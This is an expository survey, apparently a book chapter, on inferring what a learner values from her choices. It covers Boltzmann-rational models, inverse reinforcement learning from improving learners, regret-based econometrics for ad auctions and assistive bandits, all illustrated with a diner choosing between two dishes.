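Bilirubin, the third blood measure in the MELD score, did not gain importance until 2008. Hüyük and colleagues suggest its smaller weight in the score made it matter less until patients became sicker. This may be right, but they came up with the explanation after seeing the result, and they warn against using the method to look for trends and then explain them. They also say the method does not reveal anyone's real intentions.

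Researchers could check the estimates better by writing down, before running the analysis, what they expect a rule change to do. They could also ask doctors to rank imaginary patients and compare the answers with the inferred weights, or fit the model to decisions up to the end of one year and predict those of the next. Hüyük and colleagues argue that withholding real decisions would distort the inferred beliefs, but withholding only the latest ones should have little effect on the estimates for earlier years.

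### Fitting a learning rule when rewards are visible

Psychologists and neuroscientists usually have an easier task, because they run the experiment and see every reward. They assume a learning rule, apply it to the rewards the person received, and calculate what her estimates would have been before each choice.

The standard rule replaces the $1/n$ in the running-average update with a constant learning rate, $\alpha$. The estimate for the chosen option moves by a fraction $\alpha$ of the prediction error, which is the reward she received minus the reward she expected. Whereas a running average weights all past rewards equally, a constant rate makes older rewards gradually lose influence, which suits a learner whose options may change. With a rate of 0.3, for example, the latest reward always counts for 30 per cent of the new estimate.

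The Boltzmann formula then turns the estimates into choice probabilities. Multiplying together the probabilities of all the choices she actually made gives the likelihood, and researchers look for the values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that make it as high as possible. For the diner's four visits, with both dishes starting at 0.5, two different settings give these results:

| Visit | Order and reward | Estimates before (laksa, dumplings) with α = 0.3, β = 9 | Probability of her order | Estimates before (laksa, dumplings) with α = 0.9, β = 3 | Probability of her order |
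|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | laksa, 0 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | dumplings, 1 | 0.35, 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.05, 0.50 | 0.79 |
| 3 | dumplings, 0 | 0.35, 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.05, 0.95 | 0.94 |
| 4 | dumplings, 0 | 0.35, 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.05, 0.10 | 0.53 |

The likelihood of her choices is 0.27 under the slower learning rate and 0.20 under the faster one, which slightly favours the slower rate. With the slower rate, she changes her estimates little after each meal and nearly always follows them, whereas with the faster rate she overreacts to each meal and chooses carelessly. Up to the third visit, both settings predict the same behaviour because only the product of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ matters, even though the estimated gap before that visit is 0.3 under the slower rate and 0.9 under the faster one.

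Researchers therefore check whether their data can separate such cases. In a parameter-recovery test, they simulate learners with known learning rates, fit the model to the simulated choices, and see whether they get the same rates back. If the rates don't match, a good fit to real people's choices is weak evidence of how fast those people learn.

Researchers must also choose between learning rules, such as one with a single learning rate and one with separate rates for good and bad surprises. Adding parameters to a model never worsens its best fit to past choices, so researchers either penalise extra parameters or test the model on choices not used to fit it. Standard versions of both methods assume independent observations, but a learner's choices depend on what she chose and received before. In *Model selection for behavioral learning data and applications to contextual bandits*, Aubert,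 Köhler and colleagues (2025) adapt both methods to dependent choices and prove error bounds close to those for independent data.

### Letting a small network find the rule

Model selection is limited to rules that researchers have already proposed. *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* (Ji-An, Benna and Mattar, 2025) instead trains a neural network to predict an individual's next choice from her past choices and rewards. The networks often have only one to four units, each of which carries one number from trial to trial, much as the standard rule carries a value estimate, but the network learns from the data how to update it.

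These networks predicted the choices of monkeys, rats and mice in experiments better than more than 30 existing models. When the researchers simulated learners with known rules, the networks predicted choices as well as the true rule did, and the best network had the same number of changing quantities as that rule.

The networks are small enough for researchers to see how each reward changes the numbers inside them. In one monkey's network, an unrewarded option's value moved towards the value of the other option, not towards zero as the standard rule would have predicted. Repeated failures therefore made the monkey indifferent between the two options rather than averse to the unrewarded one. Adding this effect to the standard rule made its predictions nearly as good as the network's. An observer using the unmodified rule would have inferred a dislike that the monkey's behaviour did not show.

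A network trained on one animal's data needed between 500 and 3,000 trials to beat the older models, but people in experiments often complete fewer than 200. Ji-An and colleagues reduced the number of trials needed by first training a large network on everyone's data, then training a small one to imitate its predictions for one individual. For one mouse, the number fell from 3,000 to 350. In the human tasks, networks of 5 to 20 units worked best, but networks of that size are harder to interpret than smaller ones.

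The numbers inside a network describe how likely the learner is to choose each option. They may not be value estimates, because she may repeat a choice out of habit without expecting more reward from it. To distinguish habit from expected reward, researchers could ask her during the experiment what reward she expects and compare her answers with the network's numbers.

### Is the randomness real?

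All these methods rely on interpreting the apparent randomness in a learner's choices. If some of it follows a pattern that the model leaves out, the inferred gaps will be wrong. Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Exploration is Random*, looked for such patterns in data from 1,392 people who chose between two slot machines. In each game, the experimenters dictated the first four choices, and people then had either one free choice or six. Their first free choice was more variable when they had six, as one would expect if they were exploring.

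A standard model with few parameters predicted this first choice correctly 79.9 per cent of the time in short games and 73.7 per cent in long ones. Neural networks raised the averages to 81.9 and 75.9 per cent, so they captured some structure that the standard model did not. But the difference between short and long games stayed at about six percentage points. It appeared even in people's first game, and including information about earlier games did not remove it.

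This supports the view that people really do choose more randomly when exploration is worth more, but it does not prove it, because the networks had no data on influences such as a passing thought or a lapse of attention.

The result also makes it harder for an observer to recover a learner's estimates. The dictated choices gave people the same kind of information in both types of game, so their estimates should have been similar, yet their choice probabilities differed. Thompson sampling does not predict this difference, because its probabilities depend only on beliefs, not on how many choices remain. Suppose a learner's estimates are the same in both types of game but she is more willing to explore in long ones, so she picks the machine she thinks better 80 per cent of the time in short games and 73 per cent in long ones. An observer using the normal-curve formula would wrongly infer that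 the gap between her estimates was 27 per cent smaller in the long games.

### Searching for rules written as programs

Researchers have also begun to use language models to write learning rules as short computer programs, which are easier for people to read than a neural network. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) compares one such system, GeCCo, with SPICE, which trains neural networks on people's choices and then looks for simple equations that describe them. GeCCo's language model can generate almost any kind of rule but inherits biases from its training data, while SPICE depends more on the behavioural data but can express fewer kinds of rule.

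A program can predict well for the wrong reasons, for instance by using a reward that the person had not yet received. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (Kwon, Seo and Lee, 2026) therefore introduces DisCo, a system that checks each candidate program before fitting it. DisCo changes future data at random and rejects any program whose present predictions then change. It also prompts the language model to remove parameters that vary too closely together, as $\alpha$ and $\beta$ can, or that hardly differ between people.

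The researchers tested DisCo on data from 386 people, who each made 90 choices among three options. The best option gave a reward 80 per cent of the time and the others 20 per cent, and the best option changed every 15 trials. The researchers scored each model on the second half of each person's choices, with a penalty for extra parameters. Lower scores are better, and random guessing would score about 99. The standard rule with two learning rates scored 76.1, and the programs that DisCo found without being given that rule averaged 70.6.

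When the search started from the standard rule, the five runs averaged only 74.5 and ranged from 70.3 to 76.7. In a different task, which involved planning, starting from an existing model gave better results than starting without one. The rule such a search finds, and the estimates it attributes to the learner, can therefore depend on where the search begins.

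## What can be inferred when the learning rule is unknown

An observer who tries to identify the learner's rule can pick the wrong one, and often he has too little data to try. He can instead make a more general assumption, for example that the learner keeps improving or that her average regret shrinks.

### A learner who keeps improving

In *Learning from a Learner*, Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019) imagine Alice learning a Japanese board game by playing against her grandfather. Her friend Bob watches but speaks no Japanese, so nobody can explain the rules to him. By copying Alice, he would only play as well as she does, but if he can tell from her improvements what counts as winning, he may end up better than both her and her grandfather.

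Alice's way of playing at any moment is her policy, $\pi(a|s)$, the probability that she takes action $a$ in situation $s$. Jacq and colleagues assume that she improves it in a particular way. She works out $Q_1(s,a)$, the total reward she can expect if she takes action $a$ and then follows her old policy $\pi_1$. Her new policy applies the Boltzmann formula to these totals:

$$\pi_2(a|s) \propto \exp\bigl(\beta\,Q_1(s,a)\bigr)$$

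The totals include a small bonus for keeping later choices varied, which stops her from settling on a single action.

For example, suppose the diner first decides whether to eat at home, which is worth 0.7, or go to the restaurant. If she goes, she orders laksa, worth 0.8, or dumplings, worth 0.5. Her old policy is to toss a coin for each decision, and $\beta = 5$. Under her new policy she orders laksa 82 per cent of the time. But when she decides whether to go, she still values the restaurant as if she would order at random. That value is 0.79, an average of 0.65 plus a variety bonus of 0.14. It is only a little above 0.7, so she goes out 61 per cent of the time.

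An observer who took the new policy for an expert's would assume that she expected to order well. To explain why she stays at home so often, he would put the meal at home at 0.75. Jacq and colleagues show that an observer who knows both policies can correct this mistake. With discount factor $d$ and next situation $s'$, the reward he recovers is

$$\bar r(s,a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\Bigl(\ln \pi_2(a|s) + d\,E\bigl[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_1(\cdot|s')\,\|\,\pi_2(\cdot|s'))\bigr]\Bigr)$$

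The KL term, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much she has changed her choice in the next situation, a change she did not allow for when she made the earlier choice. In the example, the term is 0.26. Divided by $\beta$, it adds 0.05 to the reward for going out, and the meal at home falls to its correct value of 0.70.

The recovered reward may still differ from the true one by $h(s) - d\,E[h(s')]$, the same ambiguity as for an optimal planner. The observer learns that going out for laksa is worth 0.1 more than eating at home and that going out for dumplings is worth 0.2 less, but he cannot tell how much of the reward comes from the meal and how much from the trip. If the reward depends only on the situation and each action's result is certain, only one constant remains unknown.

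The method assumes that the learner evaluates her old policy correctly, so she already knows what she wants and is learning only how to get it. But a diner who undervalues laksa after one bad bowl would "improve" by ordering more dumplings, and an observer using the formula would mistake her inaccurate estimates for her true values.

Jacq and colleagues first tested the formula on a small grid, with both policies known. The learner scored −19.7 when it moved at random and 0.72 after one improvement. An agent trained on the reward inferred from that single improvement scored 5.68, the best possible result.

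The observer then received only samples of behaviour, 1,000 actions from each policy. The learners used four different methods, but the observer always assumed the improvement rule above, with $\beta$ at less than half its true value.

| How the learner improved | Improvements observed | Learner's best score | Score of an agent trained on the recovered reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assumed rule | 3 | 4.18 | 4.68 |
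| Soft value iteration, a related planning method | 20 | 3.59 | 4.73 |
| Q-learning, from experience | 50 | 3.99 | 3.65 |
| Random steps towards the best policy | 10 | 1.76 | 3.95 |

The observer's agent did better than the learner in three cases. The exception was Q-learning, which is the method closest to the learners in earlier sections because it revises its estimates from the rewards it receives. The difference for Q-learning was small compared with the variation between runs, so it is weak evidence of a problem.

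The researchers also tested the method on four simulated robots, scaling the scores so that the learner's first observed policy scored 0 and its last scored 1. On three of the robots, agents trained on the recovered rewards scored between 1.40 and 1.54. They could score above 1 because the researchers had stopped the learner early and let the new agents train for longer. On the fourth, a hopping robot, the score was −0.99. The learner had often fallen over early in training, and Jacq and colleagues suspect that the method wrongly treated lying on the ground as a goal.

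### Following the direction of change

Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, object that people and many algorithms do not improve at every step. They give the example of a driver learning a new circuit. Her mistakes take her to places an expert would never visit, and her reactions show which of those places to avoid.

One approach is to assume that the learner adjusts her policy in the direction that raises her expected reward fastest (the gradient). A step may be too large and make her policy worse, but its direction still shows what she is trying to achieve.

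With two dishes, the diner's policy needs only one adjustable number, $\theta$, the log-odds of ordering laksa. She orders it with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. If her learning rate is $\alpha$, a gradient step gives

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,p(1-p)\,(\mu_{\text{laksa}} - \mu_{\text{dumplings}})$$

Suppose she starts by ordering laksa 50 per cent of the time, and $\alpha = 2$. Then $\theta$ rises from 0 to $2 \times 0.25 \times 0.3 = 0.15$, and she orders laksa about 54 per cent of the time. An observer who knows $\alpha$ divides 0.15 by $2 \times 0.25$ and recovers the gap of 0.3. If he instead applied the Boltzmann formula to her new policy with $\beta = 5$, he would get 0.03, because she has only just begun to act on her preference.

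Her steps become less informative as her choices settle. When she orders laksa 99 per cent of the time, the same gap changes $\theta$ by only 0.006, and an observer would need a very large number of orders to detect the change.

Ramponi and colleagues treat the reward as a weighted sum of known features. Each step in a policy with many parameters then gives the observer many equations, and he looks for the weights $w$ that fit them best:

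$$\min_w \sum_t \bigl\|\theta_{t+1} - \theta_t - \alpha_t\,G_t\,w\bigr\|^2$$

Here $G_t$ records how a small change in each parameter would affect the expected total of each feature. This is an ordinary least-squares problem with an exact solution. One step can be enough if there are at least as many parameters as features and the equations are not redundant.

If the observer doesn't know the learning rates, he can estimate them together with the weights. He then can't recover the scale of the reward, because doubling every weight and halving every learning rate predicts the same steps. He also has to estimate $G_t$ from a sample of behaviour. In theory, errors in this estimate bias the weights, and he can remove the bias only by observing more behaviour from each policy, not by observing more steps. In the paper's simulations, this bias made no visible difference.

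On a grid with five kinds of area, the method recovered the weights of four different learners, including a Q-learner. The earlier method from Jacq and colleagues failed on a gradient learner and needed more steps for two of the others. The new method also succeeded with the hopping robot, but that comparison is less even because the new method had to find weights for only two features, movement and effort, while the older method had to fit a neural network that could represent almost any reward.

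Both methods can estimate the learner's policies from her actions, but they need a good sample from each policy. A learner who revises her policy after every attempt leaves only one attempt per policy. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues, 2024) therefore fits one policy to each bundle of successive attempts. It also replaces the list of features with a neural network.

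Larger bundles contain more data but mix more policies. The paper's error bound reflects this trade-off, but it is too loose to explain the results. The experiments used bundles of 15 attempts and a discount factor of 0.999. With these values, the bound is informative only if the probability of every action changes by less than about 0.00002 between successive policies.

The method nevertheless worked well on a grid of 49 squares, where the learner made 5,000 attempts of 15 steps each. An agent trained on the recovered reward averaged 57.8, compared with 57.5 for one trained on the true reward. The first 750 attempts were enough to recover the reward's rough shape, but estimates for squares the learner seldom visited remained uncertain. The observer no longer needs to see the learner's internal parameters, but must still know the learning rate and that the learner follows the gradient.

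### Assuming only low regret

A person may not learn in any of these ways, yet still do well in the long run. Abdel Sadek and colleagues ask what an observer can infer if he knows only that the person is a no-regret learner, whose regret after $T$ rounds is at most $f(T)$.

The answer depends on what he is trying to get right. Write $\tilde\mu_t(a)$ for his estimate of an option's value in round $t$ and $b_t$ for the option he then ranks highest. The paper's main measures of his error are:

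- The best-response distance, $\sum_t [\mu^* - \mu(b_t)]$, which is the total true value someone would lose by always choosing the option he ranks highest.
- The value error, $\sum_t \max_a |\mu(a) - \tilde\mu_t(a)|$, which adds up his largest mistake about any option in each round.
- The choice-probability error, $\sum_t \mathrm{KL}(\tilde q_t\,\|\,q)$, which compares the Boltzmann probabilities $\tilde q_t$ based on his estimates with the probabilities $q$ based on the true values.

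A method succeeds on one of these measures if the total grows more slowly than $T$, so that the average error per round shrinks.

The best-response distance is easy to keep small. The observer makes any guess in the first round and afterwards names whatever the learner chose last. If values lie between 0 and 1, his first guess costs at most 1. Each later guess costs exactly what her choice cost her in the round before, so

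$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}[\mu^* - \mu(b_t)] = [\mu^* - \mu(b_1)] + \sum_{t=2}^{T}[\mu^* - \mu(a_{t-1})] \le 1 + f(T)$$

If $f(T) = \sqrt{T}$, the observer's total loss over 10,000 rounds is at most 101, or about 0.01 per round. He needs no statistics and no theory of how the agent learns, because he uses the results of her learning.

Her latest choice may be an experiment, so if he has to name a single option at the end, he should name the one she chose most often. With $K$ options, she chose it at least $T/K$ times in $T$ rounds, and each time she lost the gap between its expected reward and the best option's. Her total loss is at most $f(T)$, so the gap is at most $K f(T)/T$. For two options and 10,000 rounds, with $f(T) = 100$, this bound is 0.02.

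The same reasoning limits the gap of any option to $f(T)/N_a(T)$. If the diner ordered dumplings 500 times in 10,000 visits, they can be at most 0.2 worse than the best dish. But if she ordered them only once or twice, the limit is far above 1 and tells us nothing about how much worse they are. She may have dropped them because they were terrible or because they were very slightly worse.

No method can recover the sizes of the rewards from low regret alone. In the paper's model, an option gives the same reward every time, so a sensible diner can try each dish once and then always order the better one. If laksa is worth 0.8, she orders dumplings once and laksa from then on, whether dumplings are worth 0.5 or 0.1.

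The observer sees identical choices in the two cases, so he must give identical estimates. The two possible values of dumplings are 0.4 apart, so his errors in the two cases add up to at least 0.4 in every round. Whatever method he uses, his total value error in one case or the other is therefore at least $0.2\,T$, which is 2,000 after 10,000 rounds.

The choice-probability error grows in the same way. With $\beta = 5$, a regular customer with the diner's tastes would order laksa 82 per cent of the time in the first case and 97 per cent in the second, and the observer cannot tell which to predict.

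Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove the result with a simpler learner who always picks the same option, whether that option is worth 1 and the rest nothing or all the options are equally good. The same difficulty arises with someone who does learn, such as the diner who tries both dishes. It also remains when rewards are random, since the explore-then-commit rule described earlier tests an inferior option equally often whatever its value.

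With three or more dishes, the observer may not even be able to rank the ones she gave up. He can order for her while laksa, her favourite, is available, but if the kitchen runs out, he has little idea what to order instead.

### A learner who never stops making mistakes

The observer can measure the gaps only if the learner makes mistakes that lose a lot of reward less often than mistakes that lose little. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' other learner does this because she is Boltzmann-rational. The observer knows her fixed $\beta$, and the largest error in her estimates each round, summed over $T$ rounds, is at most $f(T)$, which grows more slowly than $T$.

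The observer takes the share $p_t(a)$ of her choices so far that went to each option and runs the formula backwards:

$$\tilde\mu_t(a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln p_t(a) + c_t$$

The constant $c_t$ is the same for every option, and the observer fixes it by convention, for example by setting the sum of all the values.

An observer would make this calculation under the fixed-expert assumption. It works for this learner because her early mistakes make up a shrinking share of the record. Suppose the diner has no preference on her first 20 visits and then learns the true values, with $\beta = 5$. After 100 visits she has ordered laksa about 75 per cent of the time, and the observer estimates a gap of 0.22. After 1,000 visits she has ordered it about 81 per cent of the time, and the estimate is 0.29, close to the true 0.3.

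The proof separates two sources of error. Her counts may differ by luck from her average choice probabilities, and those averages may differ from what her true values would produce, because she was still learning. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the observer's largest error in round $t$ is at most

$$\frac{1}{\kappa_t}\left(\frac{2}{\beta}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2K(T-1)/\delta)}{t-1}} + \frac{f(t-1)}{t-1}\right)$$

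once she has tried every option. Here $\kappa_t$ is the smallest probability of any option, whether he takes it from her counts or from the true values.

For the diner, with $f(T) = \sqrt{T}$ and 95 per cent confidence, the bound is about 0.17 after 10,000 visits and 0.02 after a million. This is very cautious, because after 10,000 visits chance variation in the counts would typically shift the estimated gap by only about 0.005.

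The factor $1/\kappa_t$ makes the reasoning of careful learners harder to infer. At $\beta = 20$, the diner would order dumplings only about once in 400 visits, and the part of the bound due to luck would be about 18 times as large.

This learner is not a no-regret learner. At $\beta = 5$ she orders dumplings on 18 per cent of visits however well she knows the menu, so she keeps losing an average of about 0.055 per visit. The Boltzmann assumption therefore describes a different kind of person from the low-regret assumption, one whose mistakes never stop and keep giving the observer evidence. If people become more careful with practice, $\beta$ rises, and a formula that holds it fixed will misjudge the gaps in reward.

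Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a similar result for a learner who moves between situations, with less weight on situations she rarely enters. For Boltzmann learners, they only conjecture bounds on the other two measures. They suggest that some method keeps the choice-probability error in a bandit within a constant times $\beta\sqrt{KT}$, and that a similar bound holds with many situations. They show that such a bound would limit the best-response distance. Both conjectures appear to be open.

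The proved result implies part of the conjecture. If all of the observer's estimates are within $e$ of the true values, the option he ranks highest has a true value within $2e$ of the best. But this guarantee weakens as the rarest option becomes rarer, while the conjectured bound depends only on the number of options, $\beta$ and $T$.

The conjecture also needs a condition on how fast the learner learns. Suppose her total error can grow as fast as $T^{0.9}$. Two sets of true values about $T^{-0.1}$ apart could then lead to the same choices for all $T$ rounds, with her estimates staying halfway between them. The observer's choice-probability error would grow roughly as $T^{0.8}$ for at least one of the two sets, which is faster than $\sqrt{T}$.

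### What a click is worth to an advertiser

An observer can infer more from low regret when they already know most of what determines the learner's reward. *Econometrics for Learning Agents* (Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2015) applies the assumption of low regret to search advertising, where companies bid for places beside the search results and pay when someone clicks. The search engine sees every bid, click and price, but does not know how much a click is worth to each advertiser.

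Economists usually infer how much an advertiser values a click by assuming an equilibrium, in which every advertiser's bid is the best response to the others. That assumption is doubtful when advertisers keep changing their bids and new campaigns start every day. Nekipelov and colleagues assume instead that an advertiser does almost as well as she would have done by always making the single bid that was best in hindsight.

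Let $v$ be the value of a click to her. For any other fixed bid $b$, the search engine can calculate how many more clicks she would have received, $\Delta P(b)$, and how much more she would have paid, $\Delta C(b)$. If her regret is at most $\epsilon$, then for every $b$

$$v\,\Delta P(b) \le \Delta C(b) + \epsilon$$

Suppose a higher bid would have brought her 20 more clicks for an extra $30, and a lower bid would have lost her 30 clicks and saved $24. If she has no regret, the 20 extra clicks were worth at most $30 to her, so $v$ is at most $1.50. The 30 clicks she would have lost were worth at least $24, so $v$ is at least $0.80. If the observer allows her a regret of $6, the range widens to between $0.60 and $1.80.

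The diner's friend cannot do this, because he does not know what she would have gained from another dish. The search engine has to infer only one number, $v$, and comparing the advertiser's bids with higher and lower ones bounds it from both sides. The method also shows the minimum regret the observer has to allow, below which no value of $v$ fits her bids.

Allowing for learning loses little precision. Under mild conditions, the error in the estimated set of values and regrets shrinks roughly as the cube root of the number of auctions sampled, so halving the error takes about eight times as many auctions. The error in methods that assume an equilibrium shrinks at almost the same rate.

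Nekipelov and colleagues applied the method to a week of data from nine advertisers on Bing. All nine changed their bids often, some several times an hour, which suggests that software was doing the bidding. For each advertisement, the researchers chose the value per click that minimised the advertiser's relative regret. On average, advertisers bid about 60 per cent of this value.

About 30 per cent of the advertisements had almost no regret or did better than any fixed bid. For the rest, regret was spread fairly evenly up to about 40 per cent of what the best fixed bid would have earned. Nekipelov and colleagues take this to mean that the advertisers were still learning how to bid for these advertisements. That is plausible, but the value of a click may also have changed during the week, and the method assumes it did not. Nobody outside the companies knew the true values, so the study cannot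 show how accurate the estimates were.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, Nisan and Noti (2016) could check the estimates because they had assigned the values themselves. In their experiment, 120 people played in groups of five, with 1,500 auctions in 25 minutes. A click was worth between 21 and 45 coins, depending on the player. The researchers told half of the players this value. The others had to work it out from their payoffs, so they were learning their own rewards as well as how to bid.

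The players never settled into an equilibrium and changed their bids more often as the game went on. Even so, the regret method was at least as accurate as the methods that assume an equilibrium. All the methods did badly for players with low values. In the second half of the game, players with the highest value lost less than 6 per cent of what the best fixed bid would have earned, while those with the lowest value lost more than 50 per cent. The players with the lowest value bid too much, perhaps because bidding sensibly meant getting the worst places. The researchers assigned the values at random, so differences in ability cannot explain the pattern.

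High regret can mean that a bidder is still learning or that she keeps making the same mistake. An observer who estimates how much she values clicks by minimising her regret will tend to treat overbidding as a sign that she values them highly.

In *A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games*, Nisan and Noti (2017) make the assumption less strict. They treat low regret as likely, not certain, and average over all possible values $x$, with weights that fall as regret rises:

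$$\hat x = \frac{\sum_x x\,e^{-\lambda\,\text{regret}(x)}}{\sum_x e^{-\lambda\,\text{regret}(x)}}$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how strongly the observer believes that people avoid regret. In one two-player game, the hidden payoff was 10. The equilibrium method gave 13.7, and the value with the lowest regret was 13. But regret rose steeply above 13 and gently below it. Lower values were therefore still plausible, and the weighted average was 10.2.

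The average errors show the same advantage across all their data. The games come from an earlier experiment with 108 sessions of 200 rounds. The auctions come from their own experiment, which used two pricing rules, VCG and GSP. Under VCG, bidding one's true value is always best. Search engines commonly use GSP.

| Data | Equilibrium assumed | Lowest regret | Weighted by regret |
|---|---|---|---|
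| Two-player games | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| VCG auctions | 5.4 | 5.1 | 3.4 |
| GSP auctions | 7.7 or 8.0, depending on the method | 6.3 | 3.9 |

The observer has to choose $\lambda$ himself, but a wide range of choices gave better results than the other methods. An average error of 3.9 coins is still large when the values are only 6 coins apart, so he could easily mistake one type of player for the next.

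## Helping an agent that is still learning what it wants

An observer usually infers someone's tastes in order to act on them. The diner's friend might start ordering for her, for example, and a film service has to decide which films to show a viewer first. But once an observer acts, he affects what the learner tries next and therefore what she can learn. Chan and colleagues gave the first formal treatment of this problem, which they call the assistive multi-armed bandit. Each round has three steps:

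1. The learner asks for an option, based on what she has tried so far and how good it was.
2. A robot hears her request and picks an option, which may be a different one.
3. The learner receives the reward from the option the robot picked. The robot does not see the reward.

At the restaurant, the diner says what she would like and her friend places the order. They succeed if the dishes she gets have low regret. He can always match her performance by ordering exactly what she asks for, so the interesting cases are where he can do better.

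### Why an expert is easier to help

Suppose the diner is an expert who knows what she likes but sometimes asks for the wrong dish by mistake. Her friend can then order whatever she has asked for most often. If she asks for the best dish a fraction $f^*$ of the time and for dish $a$ a smaller fraction $f_a$, Chan and colleagues show that the expected regret never exceeds

$$\sum_{a}\frac{\Delta(a)}{\left(\sqrt{f^*}-\sqrt{f_a}\right)^2}$$

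where the sum runs over the inferior dishes. The regular customer with $\beta = 5$ asks for laksa 82 per cent of the time and dumplings 18 per cent, so her total regret with this help is at most about 1.3, however often she eats there. Without help, she would exceed that after about 24 visits.

No helper can do as well for an agent that is still learning what it wants as for one that already knows. The helper knows no more about the dishes than someone who saw every reward, and Lai and Robbins showed that even that person's regret must keep growing with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

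### How copying can make a mistake permanent

Ordering the dish a person has requested most often can fail badly if she is still learning what she likes. Chan and colleagues prove this for a greedy learner choosing between one option whose value she knows and one whose value she does not.

Suppose the diner knows that dumplings are worth 0.5 to her, but has never tried laksa, which is worth 0.8. She starts with a uniform belief about laksa and tries it first. The bowl is bad one time in five, in which case her estimate of laksa falls to 1/3 and she asks for dumplings on the next visit. She has then asked for each dish once, and her friend breaks the tie by following her latest request. She is caught in the greedy learner's trap, so she asks for dumplings on every later visit and he always orders them. Their average regret therefore never falls below 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 per visit.

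A greedy diner could make this mistake without any help. But if a diner explores, her friend can make things worse. Suppose she asks for a random dish on one visit in ten, so that she still requests laksa 5 per cent of the time. Without her friend, she would get laksa whenever she asked for it, and two good bowls would raise her estimate from 1/3 to 3/5 and bring her back to it. Her friend mistakes these requests for slips and orders dumplings instead, which would help an expert but stops a learner from discovering her error.

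### Exploring on the learner's behalf

The friend can avoid this problem by making sure she keeps trying both dishes. Suppose that on visits 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, he alternates between laksa and dumplings, whatever she asks for. On all other visits he orders the dish she has requested most often. Over 10,000 visits he makes 100 forced orders. The 50 for dumplings add 15 to her regret, or 0.0015 per visit.

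Because she keeps tasting both dishes, her average for each approaches its true value. She eventually asks for laksa most of the time, so laksa comes to lead his count of her requests. Chan and colleagues prove that some robot of this kind makes the pair a no-regret learner whenever the learner most often requests the option with the best average to date. The robot does not need to see the rewards or know exactly how the learner chooses.

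We cannot tell from the result how long this takes. If she asks for dumplings on her first 1,000 visits and then for laksa on every visit, her friend will need another 1,000 visits before he has counted more requests for laksa than for dumplings. He would do better to give her recent requests more weight.

### A poor learner who is easy to help

Someone who learns well alone is not always the easiest person to help. A diner following a rule called win-stay-lose-shift orders the same dish again after a good meal and switches after a bad one. If she switches after 20 per cent of bowls of laksa and 50 per cent of plates of dumplings, in the long run she eats dumplings on 29 per cent of visits. She gets about 0.09 fewer good meals per visit, on average, than if she always ordered laksa, and she never improves because she ignores everything except her last meal.

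But her friend can work out from her requests exactly how good each meal was. After he orders laksa, she asks for it again next time if she enjoyed it and for something else if she did not. So he knows every reward and can use the best available learning rule, such as the Gittins index. Chan and colleagues prove that the pair can then do as well as the best possible learner working alone. This works only if he treats her requests as reports about her last meal rather than as instructions.

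They also prove a limit that applies to every learner and robot. Suppose each of $K$ options is equally likely to be the best, and the robot picks a wrong one with probability at most $f$. The learner's requests must then carry at least

$$(1-f)\log_2 K - 1$$

bits of information about which option is best. A bit is the most that one yes-or-no answer can convey. For an error rate of 10 per cent, the requests must carry at least 0.8 bits with four options and about 8 bits with 1,000. Requests cannot carry information that the learner does not have, so the robot also has to make sure that she tries enough of the options.

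### Help from a robot with the wrong model

Chan and colleagues tested these ideas on simulated learners with four options and 50 rounds. Each option paid 0 or 1, and its true value was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The learners were:

- a mostly greedy learner, who chose at random 10 per cent of the time
- a win-stay-lose-shift learner
- a Thompson sampler
- a noisy UCB learner, based on a model of how people behave in bandit tasks
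- a learner who followed the Gittins index

For comparison, they added an expert who knew the true values but also chose at random 10 per cent of the time.

They first looked at what an observer could infer from watching the learner make five choices, without helping. The scores below are logarithms of the probability density that the observer gives to the true values. His starting belief scores 0, so a negative score means watching the learner made his beliefs less accurate.

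| Actual learner | Observer knows her rule | Observer assumes an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly greedy | 0.49 | −0.23 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 0.95 | 0.13 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.02 | −0.23 |
| Noisy UCB | 0.03 | −0.30 |
| Gittins index | 0.94 | 0.20 |

An observer who knew the mostly greedy learner's rule typically gave the true values 1.6 times the density he had given them at the start. An observer who assumed the learner was an expert gave them only 0.8 times as much, so watching made his estimate worse. Knowing the rule helped little with the Thompson sampler, because five partly random choices give very little information.

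The researchers then trained a neural network to act as the robot, once for each kind of learner. They paired every robot with every learner and measured how much the help changed the total reward over 50 rounds. Each column below corresponds to the kind of learner the robot expected.

| Actual learner | Mostly greedy | Win-stay-lose-shift | Thompson | Noisy UCB | Gittins | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
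| Mostly greedy | +2.13 | −0.60 | −2.18 | −2.20 | −0.11 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | +0.94 | +3.75 | +0.80 | +0.10 | −2.21 | −1.97 |
| Thompson | +0.33 | +0.66 | +0.60 | +0.44 | −1.53 | −0.19 |
| Noisy UCB | +1.76 | −1.19 | +2.51 | +2.43 | +0.74 | +1.28 |
| Gittins | −1.09 | −0.28 | −0.77 | −0.85 | −0.71 | −1.50 |
| Expert | +0.24 | +1.17 | +1.24 | +1.28 | −3.09 | +1.46 |

The mostly greedy learner gained 2.13 from a robot that modelled her correctly and lost 3.95 when the robot treated her as an expert. Four of the five learners did worse with a robot that treated them as experts than with no help.

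But a robot can also do harm by assuming the wrong kind of learning. Leaving out the Gittins learner, who had almost nothing to gain from help, the robot expected the wrong kind of learner in 16 pairings, and its help reduced the reward in seven of them. The robot trained for the mostly greedy learner was the safest choice, since it helped everyone except the Gittins learner. Chan and colleagues do not explain why it worked so widely.

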